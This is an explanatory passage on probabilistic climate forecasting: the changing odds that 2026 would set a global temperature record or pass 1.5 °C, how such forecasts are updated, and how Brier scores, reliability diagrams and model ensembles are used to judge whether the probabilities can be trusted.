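P(H) is the probability of the event before the data arrive, and P(D | H) is the probability of seeing those data if the event is going to happen. Data raise the probability of an event only if they are more likely when the event is going to happen than when it isn't.

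With simulated paths, the rule amounts to giving more weight to the paths that match the new data. Take the five invented paths used earlier to compare definitions of a breach. Two of the five had a five-year mean above 1.5 °C, so the probability was 40%. Suppose that the first year is now over and measured 1.45 °C, and that a path typically misses by 0.03 °C. Weighting each path by exp(−z²/2), as for the parameter sets of simple climate models, gives:

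| Path | First year (°C) | Weight | Five-year mean above 1.5 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.38 | 0.07 | no |
| B | 1.44 | 0.95 | yes |
| C | 1.35 | 0.00 | no |
| D | 1.41 | 0.41 | no |
| E | 1.46 | 0.95 | yes |

Paths B and E now have 1.89 of the total weight of 2.37, so the probability rises to 80%. The first year was below the threshold, but it doubled the odds because the paths that started warm were the ones that ended warm.

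Forecasters of the current year usually use a simpler method, in which they add the latest data to a statistical model, run it again and publish the new result. Hausfather describes his version in The Climate Brink's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026). He uses a regression to estimate how the annual temperature depends on the calendar year, the previous year's temperature, the average temperature so far this year, the latest month's temperature, and the observed and forecast state of El Niño. The regression is based on data from 1950–2025, excluding years with major volcanic eruptions. He then makes 10,000 random draws, varying both the regression's error and the El Niño forecast. The share of draws warmer than 2024 is the estimated chance of a record.

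If the model is right, this gives much the same answer as Bayes' rule, because the regression already describes how annual temperatures vary among years with a similar start. The two answers can differ when the new data are unlike any past data, or when the forecaster changes the model between runs. Vera-Valdés and Kvist, for example, kept the same equations when they refitted their model to data ending in 2016, so they could attribute the later shift in dates to the added data.

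Small choices in the method change the estimate even with the same data. At the end of July, Hausfather's main estimate for a 2026 record was 32%. It was 35% when he left out one of the 14 El Niño models, as he had to for comparisons with earlier months, and 37% when he used an El Niño index that does not subtract the background warming of the tropical oceans. He preferred the adjusted index because the forecast El Niño was so strong that its unadjusted values lay outside the historical range.

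### The arithmetic of a part-finished year

Part of the update needs no model. If the first k months of a year average m, the remaining months must average more than

(12c − k·m) / (12 − k)

for the whole year to exceed c. (This treats all months as equally long.) In Carbon Brief's average of six datasets, 2024 stood at 1.52 °C, so 2026 had to do the following to beat it:

| Data through | Average so far (°C) | Months left | Average they had to exceed (°C) |
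|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.41 | 9 | 1.56 |
| June | 1.39 | 6 | 1.65 |
| September | 1.45 | 3 | 1.73 |

The first half of 2026 averaged 1.39 °C, 0.13 °C below the target, so the second half had to average 0.13 °C above the target for the year to reach it. Hausfather wrote in July that the temperatures so far would, on their own, have made a record unlikely. His central estimate of 1.51 °C for the year assumed a second half at about 1.63 °C, about 0.24 °C warmer than the first.

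July to September averaged about 1.57 °C, below the required pace, so the average needed over the last three months rose to 1.73 °C. Yet Hausfather raised the chance of a record from 35% in July to 67% in early November, because El Niño was still strengthening and he expected a much warmer end to the year. The revision was small in degrees, since going from 35% to 67% on a normal curve takes a shift of 0.83 standard deviations, which is 0.03 °C with July's spread and less with November's narrower spread.

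Rounding also matters more as the year runs out. The published averages have two decimals, so with three months left, rounding could move the required 1.73 °C by 0.035 °C either way. The required average depends on the dataset too. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026) put January to September at about 1.47 °C. The last three months would have had to average more than 1.79 °C for 2026 to exceed the WMO's figure of 1.55 °C for 2024.

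The spread also narrows because the remaining months make up less of the annual average. After June, an error of 0.10 °C in the forecast for the remaining months changes the annual figure by 0.05 °C, and after September by only 0.025 °C. The uncertainty in the annual figure can therefore shrink considerably even if the monthly forecasts do not improve.

### The odds of a record in 2026

When 2026 began, the Pacific was still in a La Niña and few forecasters expected a record. The central estimate in the Met Office's *2026 outlook* (2025) was 1.46 °C, well below the 2024 figure. Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* described fourth place as the most likely outcome and a record as improbable but possible.

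The table shows the subsequent odds of a record. Hausfather reconstructed his figures for dates before July by running his July model with only the data and El Niño forecasts available at each date. Berkeley Earth's figures are as published.

| Data through | Hausfather: record year | Berkeley Earth: record year | Berkeley Earth: above 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | 10% | |
| February | | 16% | 30% |
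| March | 7% | 5% | |
| April | 16% | | |
| May | 24% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| June | 27% | 12% | 72% |
| July (Hausfather: mid-July) | 35% | 69% | 99% |
| August | | 93% | |
| September | 67% | 96% | |
| October | | 97% | virtually certain |

From February to May, Berkeley Earth's odds fell while Hausfather's rose. Berkeley Earth's *February 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) had raised the odds because a strong El Niño had become more likely. The following months were not especially warm, and the *May 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) lowered the odds to 2.5%. Global temperature lags El Niño by about three months, so an El Niño peaking at the end of the year seemed likely to warm 2027 rather than 2026. Hausfather's model used the same temperatures but responded more to the El Niño forecasts, which were getting stronger every month.

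He also measured how much each cause contributed to the rise in his reconstructed probability, which was 28 percentage points between the March data and mid-July. Updating the temperatures to June while keeping the March El Niño forecast added a little over four points. Switching to the July forecast accounted for the remaining 84% of the rise. The average for the year so far had fallen from 1.41 to 1.39 °C, so the four points must have come from something other than a higher average, probably the warm latest month and the smaller number of months left.

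How much of the increase in probability is attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the causes are added. For example, a forecast 0.12 °C below the record with a standard deviation of 0.08 °C gives a 7% chance of breaking it. If warmer observations and a stronger El Niño forecast each raise the predicted temperature by 0.05 °C, the first to be added raises the chance by 12 points to 19%, and the second raises it by 21 points to 40%. Hausfather added the observations first, which tends to make their share look small. However, their 4 points and El Niño's 24 are far enough apart that El Niño would very likely remain the main cause in either order.

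The reconstruction does not show the third cause, a changed method. Carbon Brief's April report gave 2026 a 19% chance of a record, whereas the July model gives 7% with the March data and 16% with the April data. At least three points of the difference therefore came from changes to the model, and as many as 12 if the April report used El Niño forecasts no newer than March's. The published odds rose by 16 points between April and July, but on a consistent method they rose by up to 28.

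### Why Berkeley Earth's odds jumped

With data through June, Berkeley Earth's own forecast system gave a 12% chance of a record in its dataset, while Hausfather's model gave 66% for the same dataset. Hausfather, who also works for Berkeley Earth, attributes most of the gap to the El Niño forecasts in his model. In most years these forecasts add little information beyond the state of the Pacific at the start of the year, but they matter in the rare years when a strong El Niño is forming, such as 1997, 2015 and 2023.

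Berkeley Earth's *June 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) warned that a system calibrated on past behaviour might underestimate an El Niño stronger than any before it, and noted that other approaches gave perhaps a 25% chance. A month later, Berkeley Earth's estimate rose from 12% to 69%, slightly above the figure Hausfather had calculated from the June data.

That jump came mostly from a warmer forecast for August to December, not from July's temperature. Berkeley Earth's likely range for the year moved from 1.45–1.59 °C to 1.52–1.65 °C, which raised its midpoint by about 0.065 °C. Because one month is a twelfth of the year, July would have had to be almost 0.8 °C warmer than expected to cause that rise alone. July's figure was 1.56 °C, close to the average that the June forecast implied for the second half of the year. By the same arithmetic, the forecast for August to December rose from about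 1.57 to 1.73 °C.

Part of the reason was a stronger El Niño forecast, whose median peak rose from 3.6 to 4.0 °C on the Pacific index. But Vera-Valdés and Kvist estimated that each degree on the index adds 0.08 °C to global temperature in GISTEMP, so this would account for only about 0.03 °C. The rest of the change suggests that the forecast model began to respond differently to El Niño. Berkeley Earth's *July 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) notes that the model had come into closer agreement with the El Niño forecasts, but does not say whether its designers had altered it. The new forecast held up well, with August at 1.71 °C and October at 1.80 °C.

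The chance of passing 1.5 °C had jumped a month earlier, from 8.5% to 72%. If the spread was about the same in both months, the centre of the forecast must have risen by about 0.07 °C, again far more than one month's temperature could explain. Revisions to older data may have contributed. For February, Berkeley Earth had received data from only about 6,000 weather stations instead of the usual 20,000, and warned that the result might change. It initially put that month at 1.55 °C, but in its July update it described July as the first month of 2026 above 1.5 °C, so it had apparently lowered the February figure by then.

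The later updates changed the probability less. *August 2026 Temperature Update* (Rohde, 2026) raised the chance of a record to 93%, and *October 2026 Temperature Update* (Rohde, 2026) put it at 97% by 19 November.

### The position in early December

Copernicus was much less confident of a record in ERA5, where 2024 had been especially warm. On 6 November it gave 2026 about a 20% chance of matching or beating 2024 (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). That estimate used data through October, and November then averaged 2.05 °C in ERA5.

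A surprise of that size can matter even this late in the year. If the calculation had assumed that November would be as warm as October, which averaged 1.75 °C, November's extra 0.30 °C added 0.025 °C to the annual average. In July, the forecast for ERA5 was only 0.05 °C below the record. In early December, Hausfather expected 2026 to finish at around 1.6 °C in ERA5, level with the 1.60 °C that Copernicus reports for 2024. The 20% estimate was therefore out of date within a month, and the record in that dataset was too close to call.

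The 67% chance of a record in the six-dataset average, estimated on 3 November, also predates the exceptional November, so the probability is presumably higher now. In July, Hausfather forecast a 63% chance that 2026 would exceed 1.5 °C. In November, both Copernicus and Berkeley Earth described this as virtually certain.

El Niño has little further influence on the 2026 result. At the end of November it was close to its peak and likely to last until at least March 2027, according to WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026). Because global temperature lags behind Pacific temperatures, more of El Niño's effect will fall in 2027. Hausfather's estimate for that year rose from 1.57 °C in December 2025 to 1.71 °C in July 2026, as El Niño forecasts strengthened. In November he gave 2027 a 96% chance of being the warmest year on record.

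### Whether the odds moved too much

Borenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press that by August, Hausfather was increasing the odds "nearly every month". Steady increases can be a sign that the earlier probabilities left out available information. A probability should reflect everything already known, so a forecaster who expects to raise it next month should raise it now. Future changes should therefore average zero, although any one can be large.

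The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test of how much a probability moves. Let p₀ be the first probability and p₁, p₂ and so on the later ones. If each expected change is zero, then

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²].

Adding up all the steps cancels everything except the last term and the first. At the end the event has either happened or not, so the final probability is 1 or 0 and equals its own square. Its expected value is p₀, and the expected sum of the squared changes is

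p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance and doesn't change it until the result is known. The squared change is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals 0.1 × 0.9. A forecaster who starts at 10% and updates every week makes more and smaller changes, but the expected sum of squared changes is the same. A consistently higher sum suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news or started out too sure.

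The 2025 row below uses odds from past updates listed in Berkeley Earth's *September 2026 Temperature Update* (2026). The odds rose from 6% at the start of 2025 to 30% and then 38%, then fell to 34% and to 5% in May. That year did not set a record.

| Series | First probability | Expected sum | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausfather for 2026, reconstructed to July, then November | 7% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
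| Hausfather for 2026, as published in April, June, July and November | 19% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Berkeley Earth for 2026 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Berkeley Earth for 2025, including the outcome | 6% | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Up to mid-July, the squared changes in Hausfather's reconstructed odds added up to only 0.02, seemingly well within the expected 0.07. The single step to 67% then added 0.10. The final step will add another 0.11 if 2026 is warmer than 2024 in the six-dataset average and 0.45 if it isn't, so a low midyear sum isn't evidence of good updating. The published odds are also fairer to test than the reconstructed ones, because the early reconstructed figures come from a model that Hausfather finished later, and nobody had the chance to act on them.

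Berkeley Earth's odds for 2026 moved more than four times as much as expected, mostly because of the jump from 12% to 69%. The squared changes for the February, May, June and July updates alone add up to 0.35, compared with an expected 0.13, so the finding that the odds moved more than expected does not depend much on the starting point.

Even so, a single year can't show whether the updating was sound, because p₀(1 − p₀) is an average over many forecasts. When an event with a 10% chance happens, the probability has to rise from 0.10 to 1, and the forecaster in the example who waited for the result would score 0.81 without having made a mistake. More generally, a quantity that is never negative can be at least k times its average no more than 1/k of the time. If 2026 sets a record in Berkeley Earth's data, the sum will be about 4.5 times its expected value, and a coherent forecaster could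 get a sum at least that large up to 22% of the time. Adding 2025 gives a total of 0.56 against an expected 0.15, and the limit is then 26%.

When Berkeley Earth published its 12% figure in June, it warned that its system might be underestimating El Niño. That warning is more informative than the sum. Someone who took it seriously would have expected the next figure to be higher, and so should already have used a higher probability. The 12% was a model's output, and Berkeley Earth's actual judgement was probably between that and the 25% from other approaches.

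### What a hot year implies about long-term warming

The record-year forecast will be resolved in January 2027, but the Paris limits concern long-term warming. A hot year should raise the probability that long-term warming has reached 1.5 °C, by an amount that depends on how much of the heat has a temporary cause.

As a simplified example, suppose that before 2026 began, the best estimate of long-term warming in that year was 1.45 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.10 °C. This gives a 31% chance that long-term warming was above 1.5 °C. Suppose also that the observed warming for the year is 1.60 °C, and that single years typically differ from the long-term level by 0.10 °C. Because the two uncertainties are equal, Bayes' rule puts the new estimate halfway between 1.45 and 1.60 °C, at 1.525 °C, and the chance rises to 64%. But if El Niño is known to have added 0.10 °C, subtracting it lowers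 the year's value to 1.50 °C. The new estimate is then 1.475 °C, and the chance rises only to 36%.

The calculation also assumes that errors in the annual figure and in the earlier estimate are unrelated. But both use the same 1850–1900 baseline, so a 0.10 °C error in the baseline puts the same error in both. Another hot year does not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

Bevacqua and colleagues found that the first year above 1.5 °C most probably falls within the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C. They first checked thresholds that the world has already passed, from 0.6 to 1.0 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, and the pattern held for each one. They then tested 1.5 °C with climate models and found that the pattern should hold there too, unless emissions fall very rapidly.

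The exception for rapid emission cuts follows from the rate of warming. The first year above 1.5 °C lies within the 20-year period if the midpoint of that period is no more than about ten years away. At 0.27 °C per decade, this requires long-term warming of at least 1.23 °C in that first year, which is the lower end of Thorne and colleagues' range for the end of 2024. If warming slowed to 0.10 °C per decade, it would require at least 1.40 °C, which is their central estimate, so the chance that the year lies within the period would be only about even. If warming stopped below 1.5 °C, there would be no such period.

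The five historical thresholds provide weaker support than five separate tests would, because they all come from one period of nearly continuous warming and neighbouring thresholds share many of the same years. The conclusion is also modest, since the crossing could still be up to ten years away even if the 20-year period has begun.

Alex Cannon (2025) reached a stronger conclusion in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach …*. June 2024 was the twelfth month in a row at or above 1.5 °C. Cannon looked for the first such run in climate model simulations, where later temperatures are available, so the 20-year average is known. In most simulations, long-term warming had passed 1.5 °C well before the run occurred. He added that a breach would be virtually certain if the run lasted more than 18 months.

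A run of 12 months at or above 1.5 °C is a stricter test than a warm year because even the coolest month has to reach the threshold. In a typical simulation, that doesn't happen until the long-term level is above 1.5 °C. Whether the same is true of the real world depends on how realistically the models simulate variation from month to month and year to year. If the real climate varies more than the simulated one, it can produce a 12-month run at a lower level of long-term warming, and the simulations overstate what the run implies. A model that warms too early matters less, since Cannon compares the run with the long-term average of the same simulation.

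Direct estimates from Thorne and colleagues and the WMO point to a later crossing and imply only about a 16 or 17% chance that it had happened by the end of 2024. Using Bayes' rule to combine Cannon's evidence with these estimates would give a probability above 17% but below the one from the simulations alone. Combining them is not simple, because the direct estimates already include the heat of 2023 and 2024, which should not count twice.

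In ERA5 the run ended when July 2024 measured 1.48 °C, well short of 18 months. A nine-month run followed from August 2024 to April 2025, and another began in August 2026. Xinhua reported that October was the third month in a row above 1.5 °C, and November was the fourth. If every month stays above 1.5 °C, the run will reach 12 months in July 2027. Copernicus expects the average for 2023–2026 to exceed 1.5 °C. A four-year average removes more short-term variability than a single year does, but this one includes two El Niños, so it is probably still higher than the long-term level.

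## Testing whether the probabilities can be trusted

A forecaster can update the odds correctly and still give odds that are too high or too low. Detecting this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome can't prove a probability wrong unless the probability was 0 or 100%. For example, the WMO's forecast of a 48% chance of a year above 1.5 °C in 2022–2026 was compatible with either result.

### Calibration and sharpness

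A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Similarly, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 90% ranges.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If one year in five sets a record, a forecaster who says 20% every year is well calibrated but doesn't show which years are more likely to set one. A useful forecast must also be sharp, meaning it gives a narrow range or, for a yes-or-no event, a probability close to 0 or 100%. A forecaster who is sharp but not calibrated is overconfident.

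The Brier score combines the two in one number. Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over N forecasts, the score is

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

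Grouping the forecasts by their stated probability splits the score into three parts:

BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts with probability pₖ, fₖ is how often the event followed those forecasts, and f is how often it happened overall. The first part, reliability, measures calibration and is best at 0. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, so a high value improves the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events.

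Take 20 invented forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The overall frequency is 45%, so reliability is 0.025, resolution is 0.0225 and uncertainty is 0.2475. The score is 0.025 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. This forecaster could tell likely cases from unlikely ones, but overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Forecasting 30% and 60% instead would have lowered the score to 0.225.

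A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points are at (20, 30) and (80, 60), and the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfidence. With so few cases, though, chance could produce the same pattern. Even if the true probability is 80%, six or fewer events will occur in ten cases about 12% of the time.

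### Two five-year forecasts

The longest-running threshold forecast gives the chance that at least one of the next five years will exceed 1.5 °C. So far, two of these forecasts cover periods that don't overlap and have known results. Smith and colleagues gave a 10% chance for 2017–2021, and no year passed the threshold. The WMO gave a 48% chance for 2022–2026, and 2024 reached 1.55 °C.

The first forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 and the second (0.48 − 1)² = 0.27. The mean is 0.14, or 0.13 with the second forecast rounded to 50%, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The whole advantage comes from the first forecast, because a forecast of 48% scores close to 0.25 whatever happens. Using the WMO's later figure of 20% for 2017–2021 instead of 10% would raise the mean to 0.16.

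Two cases are too few to establish calibration. If the stated probabilities were right, the chance of this pair of results was 0.90 × 0.48 = 43%. If the true chances had been 30% and 80%, it would have been 56%, so a very different pair of probabilities fits the results slightly better. Even a simple test, such as whether events given a 10% chance really happen 20% of the time, would need about 36 cases for the gap to reach two standard errors. At one case every five years, that would take 180 years.

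Using every annual edition gives more forecasts but little more evidence, because the forecast periods overlap. The WMO has published seven editions since 2020, with probabilities that rose from 20% to 91%. The year 2024 falls within the first five periods and determines the outcome of all five. The other two depend on 2026, which is almost certain to exceed 1.5 °C. If it does, the mean score for the seven forecasts is 0.21. If 2024 had been 0.06 °C cooler, the first two forecasts would have had the opposite result, and the mean score would have been less than half as large, at 0.09.

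Several forecasts about the same period also overlap. The 2022 edition also gave a 93% chance of a new record, which 2023 set, and a 10% chance that the five-year mean would exceed 1.5 °C, which won't happen because 2026 would have to average about 1.9 °C. Both forecasts score very well, but they depend on the same few hot years as the 48% forecast.

A first crossing also happens only once. While the threshold was far away, the right probability was always close to 0%, and within a few years it will always be close to 100%. Anyone who knows that the world is warming can get both right. Only forecasts made near the crossing are difficult, and there are few of them. Including decades of easy forecasts would improve the average score without showing whether a stated 40% could be trusted.

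### What the hindcasts test

Smith and colleagues had too few crossings to test against, so they tested how well hindcasts since 1960 predicted rises of 0.25 to 0.45 °C above the year before each forecast began. They chose this range because passing 1.5 °C in 2017–2021 required a year 0.36 °C warmer than 2016. Rises in this range had happened before, so they could draw a reliability diagram.

They found that the stated probabilities generally matched the observed frequencies, though forecasts of around 30 to 40% may have been somewhat too high. They resampled the observations 5,000 times to measure the uncertainty and drew a 5–95% bar around each frequency. In every group of probabilities, the bar for at least one of the thresholds reached the diagonal, where the stated probability equals the observed frequency. They concluded that the probabilities were "reasonably reliable".

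That test is lenient because each group gets several chances to pass. The thresholds are also closely related, since any rise of 0.45 °C is also a rise of 0.25 °C. Hindcasts starting each year overlap, so those from 1960 to 2016 cover only about 11 separate five-year periods. When Smith and colleagues compared the size of forecast errors, they resampled three years at a time to allow for the similarity of neighbouring years. They don't mention doing this for the reliability diagram, and if they didn't, its bars are probably too short.

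Hindcasts also have some advantages over real forecasts. The researchers measured each model's drift using the same hindcasts they then tested, which almost guaranteed that correcting for it would remove the average error. They list volcanic aerosols among the outside influences in the simulations. If these included eruptions after the start date, the hindcasts used information that no forecaster would have had.

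The test is also limited because it measures rises from a recent year and so does not check the offset from 1850–1900. Hermanson and colleagues showed that uncertainty in the offset alone could put the 2021 forecast anywhere between 25% and 65%. A model could therefore have perfectly reliable hindcasts and still give an unreliable probability of passing 1.5 °C.

The WMO has high confidence in its forecasts of global temperature because their skill in hindcasts for 1960–2018 is "very high", meaning a correlation of at least 0.8. But a steady warming trend produces a high correlation by itself. If temperature rose by 1 °C in a straight line over those 59 years, with random variations of 0.1 °C from year to year, a forecaster who predicted only the straight line would achieve a correlation of about 0.94 without predicting any of the variations.

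The WMO also reports a skill score based on squared errors and a table of how often the hindcasts correctly predicted a five-year mean above the 1991–2020 average. These measures help assess the models, but none tests the 91% chance of a year above 1.5 °C.

Hermanson and colleagues regard real forecasts as the strongest test, but forecasters have made decadal predictions in real time only since the early 2000s. The WMO compares maps of its latest completed forecasts with maps of observations. For temperature, the correlation between the predicted and observed patterns was 0.79 for 2021–2025 and 0.62 for 2025 alone. This correlation is unaffected by an error that is the same everywhere, so a forecast 0.3 °C too cool across the planet could still score 1, even though an error that large would make a threshold probability unreliable.

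The maps also mark where observations fell outside the forecast's 90% range. In a calibrated forecast, this would happen over about a tenth of the map on average. For air pressure in 2017–2021, observations fell outside the range in most regions, even where the models predicted the right direction of change. The temperature forecast did much better, so the ensemble's spread can be adequate for one quantity and far too narrow for another.

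### Four annual forecasts and the heat of 2023

Forecasts for the next calendar year provide results faster. The Met Office publishes one every December, and the last four are:

| Year | Central forecast (°C) | Range (°C) | Observed (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.08–1.32 | 1.45 |
| 2024 | 1.46 | 1.34–1.58 | 1.55 |
| 2025 | 1.41 | 1.29–1.53 | 1.43 |
| 2026 | 1.46 | 1.34–1.58 | about 1.52 (projected) |

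The observed values for 2023–2025 are the WMO's, and the projection for 2026 is from Hausfather, who made it in early November.

If these are 90% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least once in four years about 34% of the time, so one miss is not alarming. The size of the miss is stronger evidence of a problem. The year 2023 was 0.25 °C warmer than the central forecast, about twice the distance from the central forecast to the top of the range. With a normal distribution, that is 3.4 standard deviations, and the chance of a year at least that warm would be about one in 3,000. A forecast distribution that was too narrow or centred too low is a much more likely explanation.

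The El Niño developing in 2023 doesn't fully account for that year's heat. Hausfather notes that record warmth appeared well before El Niño peaked and was hard to explain. According to the Met Office, no earlier year had exceeded 1.3 °C.

In hindsight, the heat looks less extraordinary. Hausfather's long-term trend was 1.48 °C in November 2026 and rising by 0.34 °C per decade, so it was about 1.38 °C at the end of 2023. The warmest month of that episode, December 2023, was therefore about 0.39 °C above the trend, similar to the peaks of other large El Niños. But the trend includes the heat of 2023 and the following years, which bends it upwards. Nobody could have calculated it in December 2022, so it is not a fair standard for judging the forecast.

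The WMO's five-year forecast issued in 2022 gave a range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, which did include the temperature of 2023. That range spans the forecasts for all five years, so it is wider than a range for 2023 alone. A range 0.6 °C wide is also much less useful for planning the next year than one 0.24 °C wide.

The Met Office's ranges have stayed 0.24 °C wide since the miss. Three of the four outcomes were warmer than the central forecast, and the fourth will be too if the projection for 2026 is right. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be warm or cool, there would be a 6% chance of all four being warm. This is weak evidence that the forecasts tend to be too cool, which a wider range would not correct.

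The forecast for 2026 was much closer than the one for 2023. Dosser, Racine and colleagues (2026), in *2026 likely to be among the four hottest years on record*, reported a similar forecast of 1.44 ± 0.09 °C from Canada's climate modelling centre. Hausfather's projection of 1.52 °C falls inside both the British and Canadian ranges. He made it before the exceptionally warm November, which could lift the year slightly above the Canadian range but not the British one. In ERA5, 2026 is running at around 1.6 °C, above both ranges, but 2024 was also higher in ERA5 than in the WMO's estimate.

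The two forecasts do worse when judged as threshold forecasts. If both ranges are 90% ranges of a normal distribution, the Met Office forecast implied a 29% chance of passing 1.5 °C and the Canadian one 14%. If 2026 does pass it, their Brier scores are 0.50 and about 0.75, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. An error of 0.06 to 0.08 °C is small for a temperature forecast made a year ahead, but the threshold lay between each forecast and the outcome. Both agencies also correctly expected 2026 to be among the four warmest years, but that was much easier to predict.

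A single score is as weak a test of these forecasts as of the five-year ones, because an event given a 29% chance should sometimes happen. The two forecasts also aren't independent tests, because forecasters made both while the Pacific was in or near La Niña, and the El Niño that followed pushed the outcome above both central estimates.

### Whether a share of model runs is a probability

If the real climate were like one more member drawn at random from the WMO's ensemble, then 75% of members having a five-year mean above 1.5 °C would imply a 75% chance of the same in the real world. David Stainforth, Leonard Smith and other critics of this interpretation argue that the real climate is not like a randomly drawn member.

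Models share errors because researchers build them from the same theories, test them against the same observations and sometimes reuse each other's code. They also omit processes that nobody yet knows how to simulate. More runs reduce the sampling error in the count but not these errors. Suppose the WMO's distribution for the five-year mean is normal, centred on 1.58 °C with a standard deviation of 0.12 °C. If all the models were 0.05 °C too warm, the correct probability would be 60% instead of 75%. If they were 0.05 °C too cool, it would be 86%. The ensemble alone can't show which is true, even with thousands of members.

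In 2007 Stainforth and colleagues argued that the spread of model results is at best a lower bound on the range of uncertainty. Models may agree because the answer is well established, or because they all leave out the same thing.

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues added a more mathematical objection in 2014. They imagined a fish population that follows one equation exactly and a forecaster who uses a slightly different equation. The forecaster allows for uncertainty about the starting number of fish by running the model many times. The results closely match the real probabilities for a few steps. Then the small error in the equation grows until the model gives high probabilities to outcomes that are rare. Anyone who accepts bets at the model's odds can eventually go bankrupt. A better estimate of the starting number would not help, because the error is in the equation.

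This applies to some forecasts of crossing a temperature threshold more than others. The fish equation is chaotic, so small errors multiply at every step. Global average temperature is much more stable, because a warmer planet loses more heat to space. The hindcasts also support the models' five-year forecasts to some extent. Frigg, Smith and colleagues directed much of their criticism at projections of local conditions in the United Kingdom late this century, where errors are more serious because the projections are more detailed and look further ahead. Shared errors and missing processes are still a problem for global temperature, especially for probabilities to 2100, which nobody can check against outcomes for decades.

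Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, accept that counting model runs is not enough to establish a probability, but they still want scientists to give one. In their view, uncertainty about the future climate comes mainly from limited knowledge, so a probability can only describe what a person believes. They define this belief through betting. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance should be willing to pay up to 75p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Scientists would base that judgement on the model runs, past forecast errors, other observations and known gaps in the models.

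On this account, if 75% of the runs cross the threshold, a scientist could give a probability of 65% or 80%, as long as someone takes responsibility for the number. Rougier and Crucifix object strongly to results that hold only "assuming that the simulator is correct", because everyone knows that it isn't. If the scientists who work with a model can't judge how wrong it may be, they argue, a policymaker has no chance of doing so. They are also wary of scientists who quote the IPCC instead of giving their own judgement, since nobody takes personal responsibility for the IPCC's probabilities.

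Berkeley Earth published its 12% chance of a record in June with a warning that it might be too low, leaving readers to decide how much, if at all, to raise it. An explicit judgement would have replaced the number and the warning with a single probability that someone at Berkeley Earth was prepared to defend.

Personal judgements may be arbitrary, but checking them against outcomes partly addresses this worry. The Brier score treats a probability the same way whether it comes from a model, an expert or both. If an expert's adjustments make year-ahead forecasts worse, the adjusted forecasts will, over time, score worse than the unadjusted model. No such record can exist for 2100, so the reader has to rely on the reasons given for the judgement. Frigg and Smith's objection still applies here, because an expert who knows that a model is wrong may have no good basis for deciding how wrong it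 is. In that case, giving a range of probabilities may be more honest than giving a single one.

### Allowing for errors that the models share

The simplest correction is to widen the distribution. If the shared error has a standard deviation of u and is independent of the ensemble's own spread s, the total standard deviation is √(s² + u²). The IPCC used a cruder method for long-term projections in its 2013 report. It took the range containing 90% of the model results and called it "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66%. If the distribution is normal and the chance is exactly 66%, this multiplies the standard deviation by 1.72.

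Applied to the example of the WMO's five-year mean, the two corrections give:

| Method | Standard deviation (°C) | Chance of exceeding 1.5 °C | Chance of exceeding 1.8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread only | 0.12 | 75% | 3% |
| Adding a shared error of 0.10 °C | 0.16 | 70% | 8% |
| Treating the 90% range as a 66% range | 0.21 | 65% | 14% |

Widening the forecast distribution moves the probability of passing 1.5 °C modestly towards 50%, but it more than doubles or even quadruples the chance of a very warm five years. The choice of method therefore matters most for unlikely but damaging outcomes. How much to widen is an expert judgement, though past errors offer some guidance. If the standard deviation of the Met Office's forecast for 2023 had been 0.15 °C, about twice its implied value, a year as warm as 2023 would have had a chance of about one in 20. But that much widening would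 have made the forecasts for 2024 to 2026 unnecessarily vague.

Recalibration replaces the model's probability with the observed frequency from the reliability diagram. If events given a probability of 80% have happened 60% of the time, the forecaster says 60% the next time the model gives 80%. The WMO already calibrates some of its other probabilities in a similar way, but not the chance of passing 1.5 °C. The method can correct bias as well as overconfidence, but it needs many past cases and assumes that the model's errors stay the same as the world warms. With only about 11 separate five-year periods, a correction could easily reflect chance rather than real errors in the model.

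Rougier and Crucifix would rather change the ensemble by choosing its runs deliberately. They compare existing collections of model runs to a survey of the next 100 people to pass a lamp-post. They want researchers to vary uncertain parameters and swap whole components for alternative versions, so that the ensemble covers the plausible behaviours of the climate. Their example has four policies, three scenarios and 100 versions of a model. Running every combination to 2100 would take about 120,000 simulated years. At the computing speeds of the time, one research centre would have needed about 100 years, although sharing the work between centres could have cut this to about ten. They therefore recommend coarser, faster models over a few highly detailed runs.

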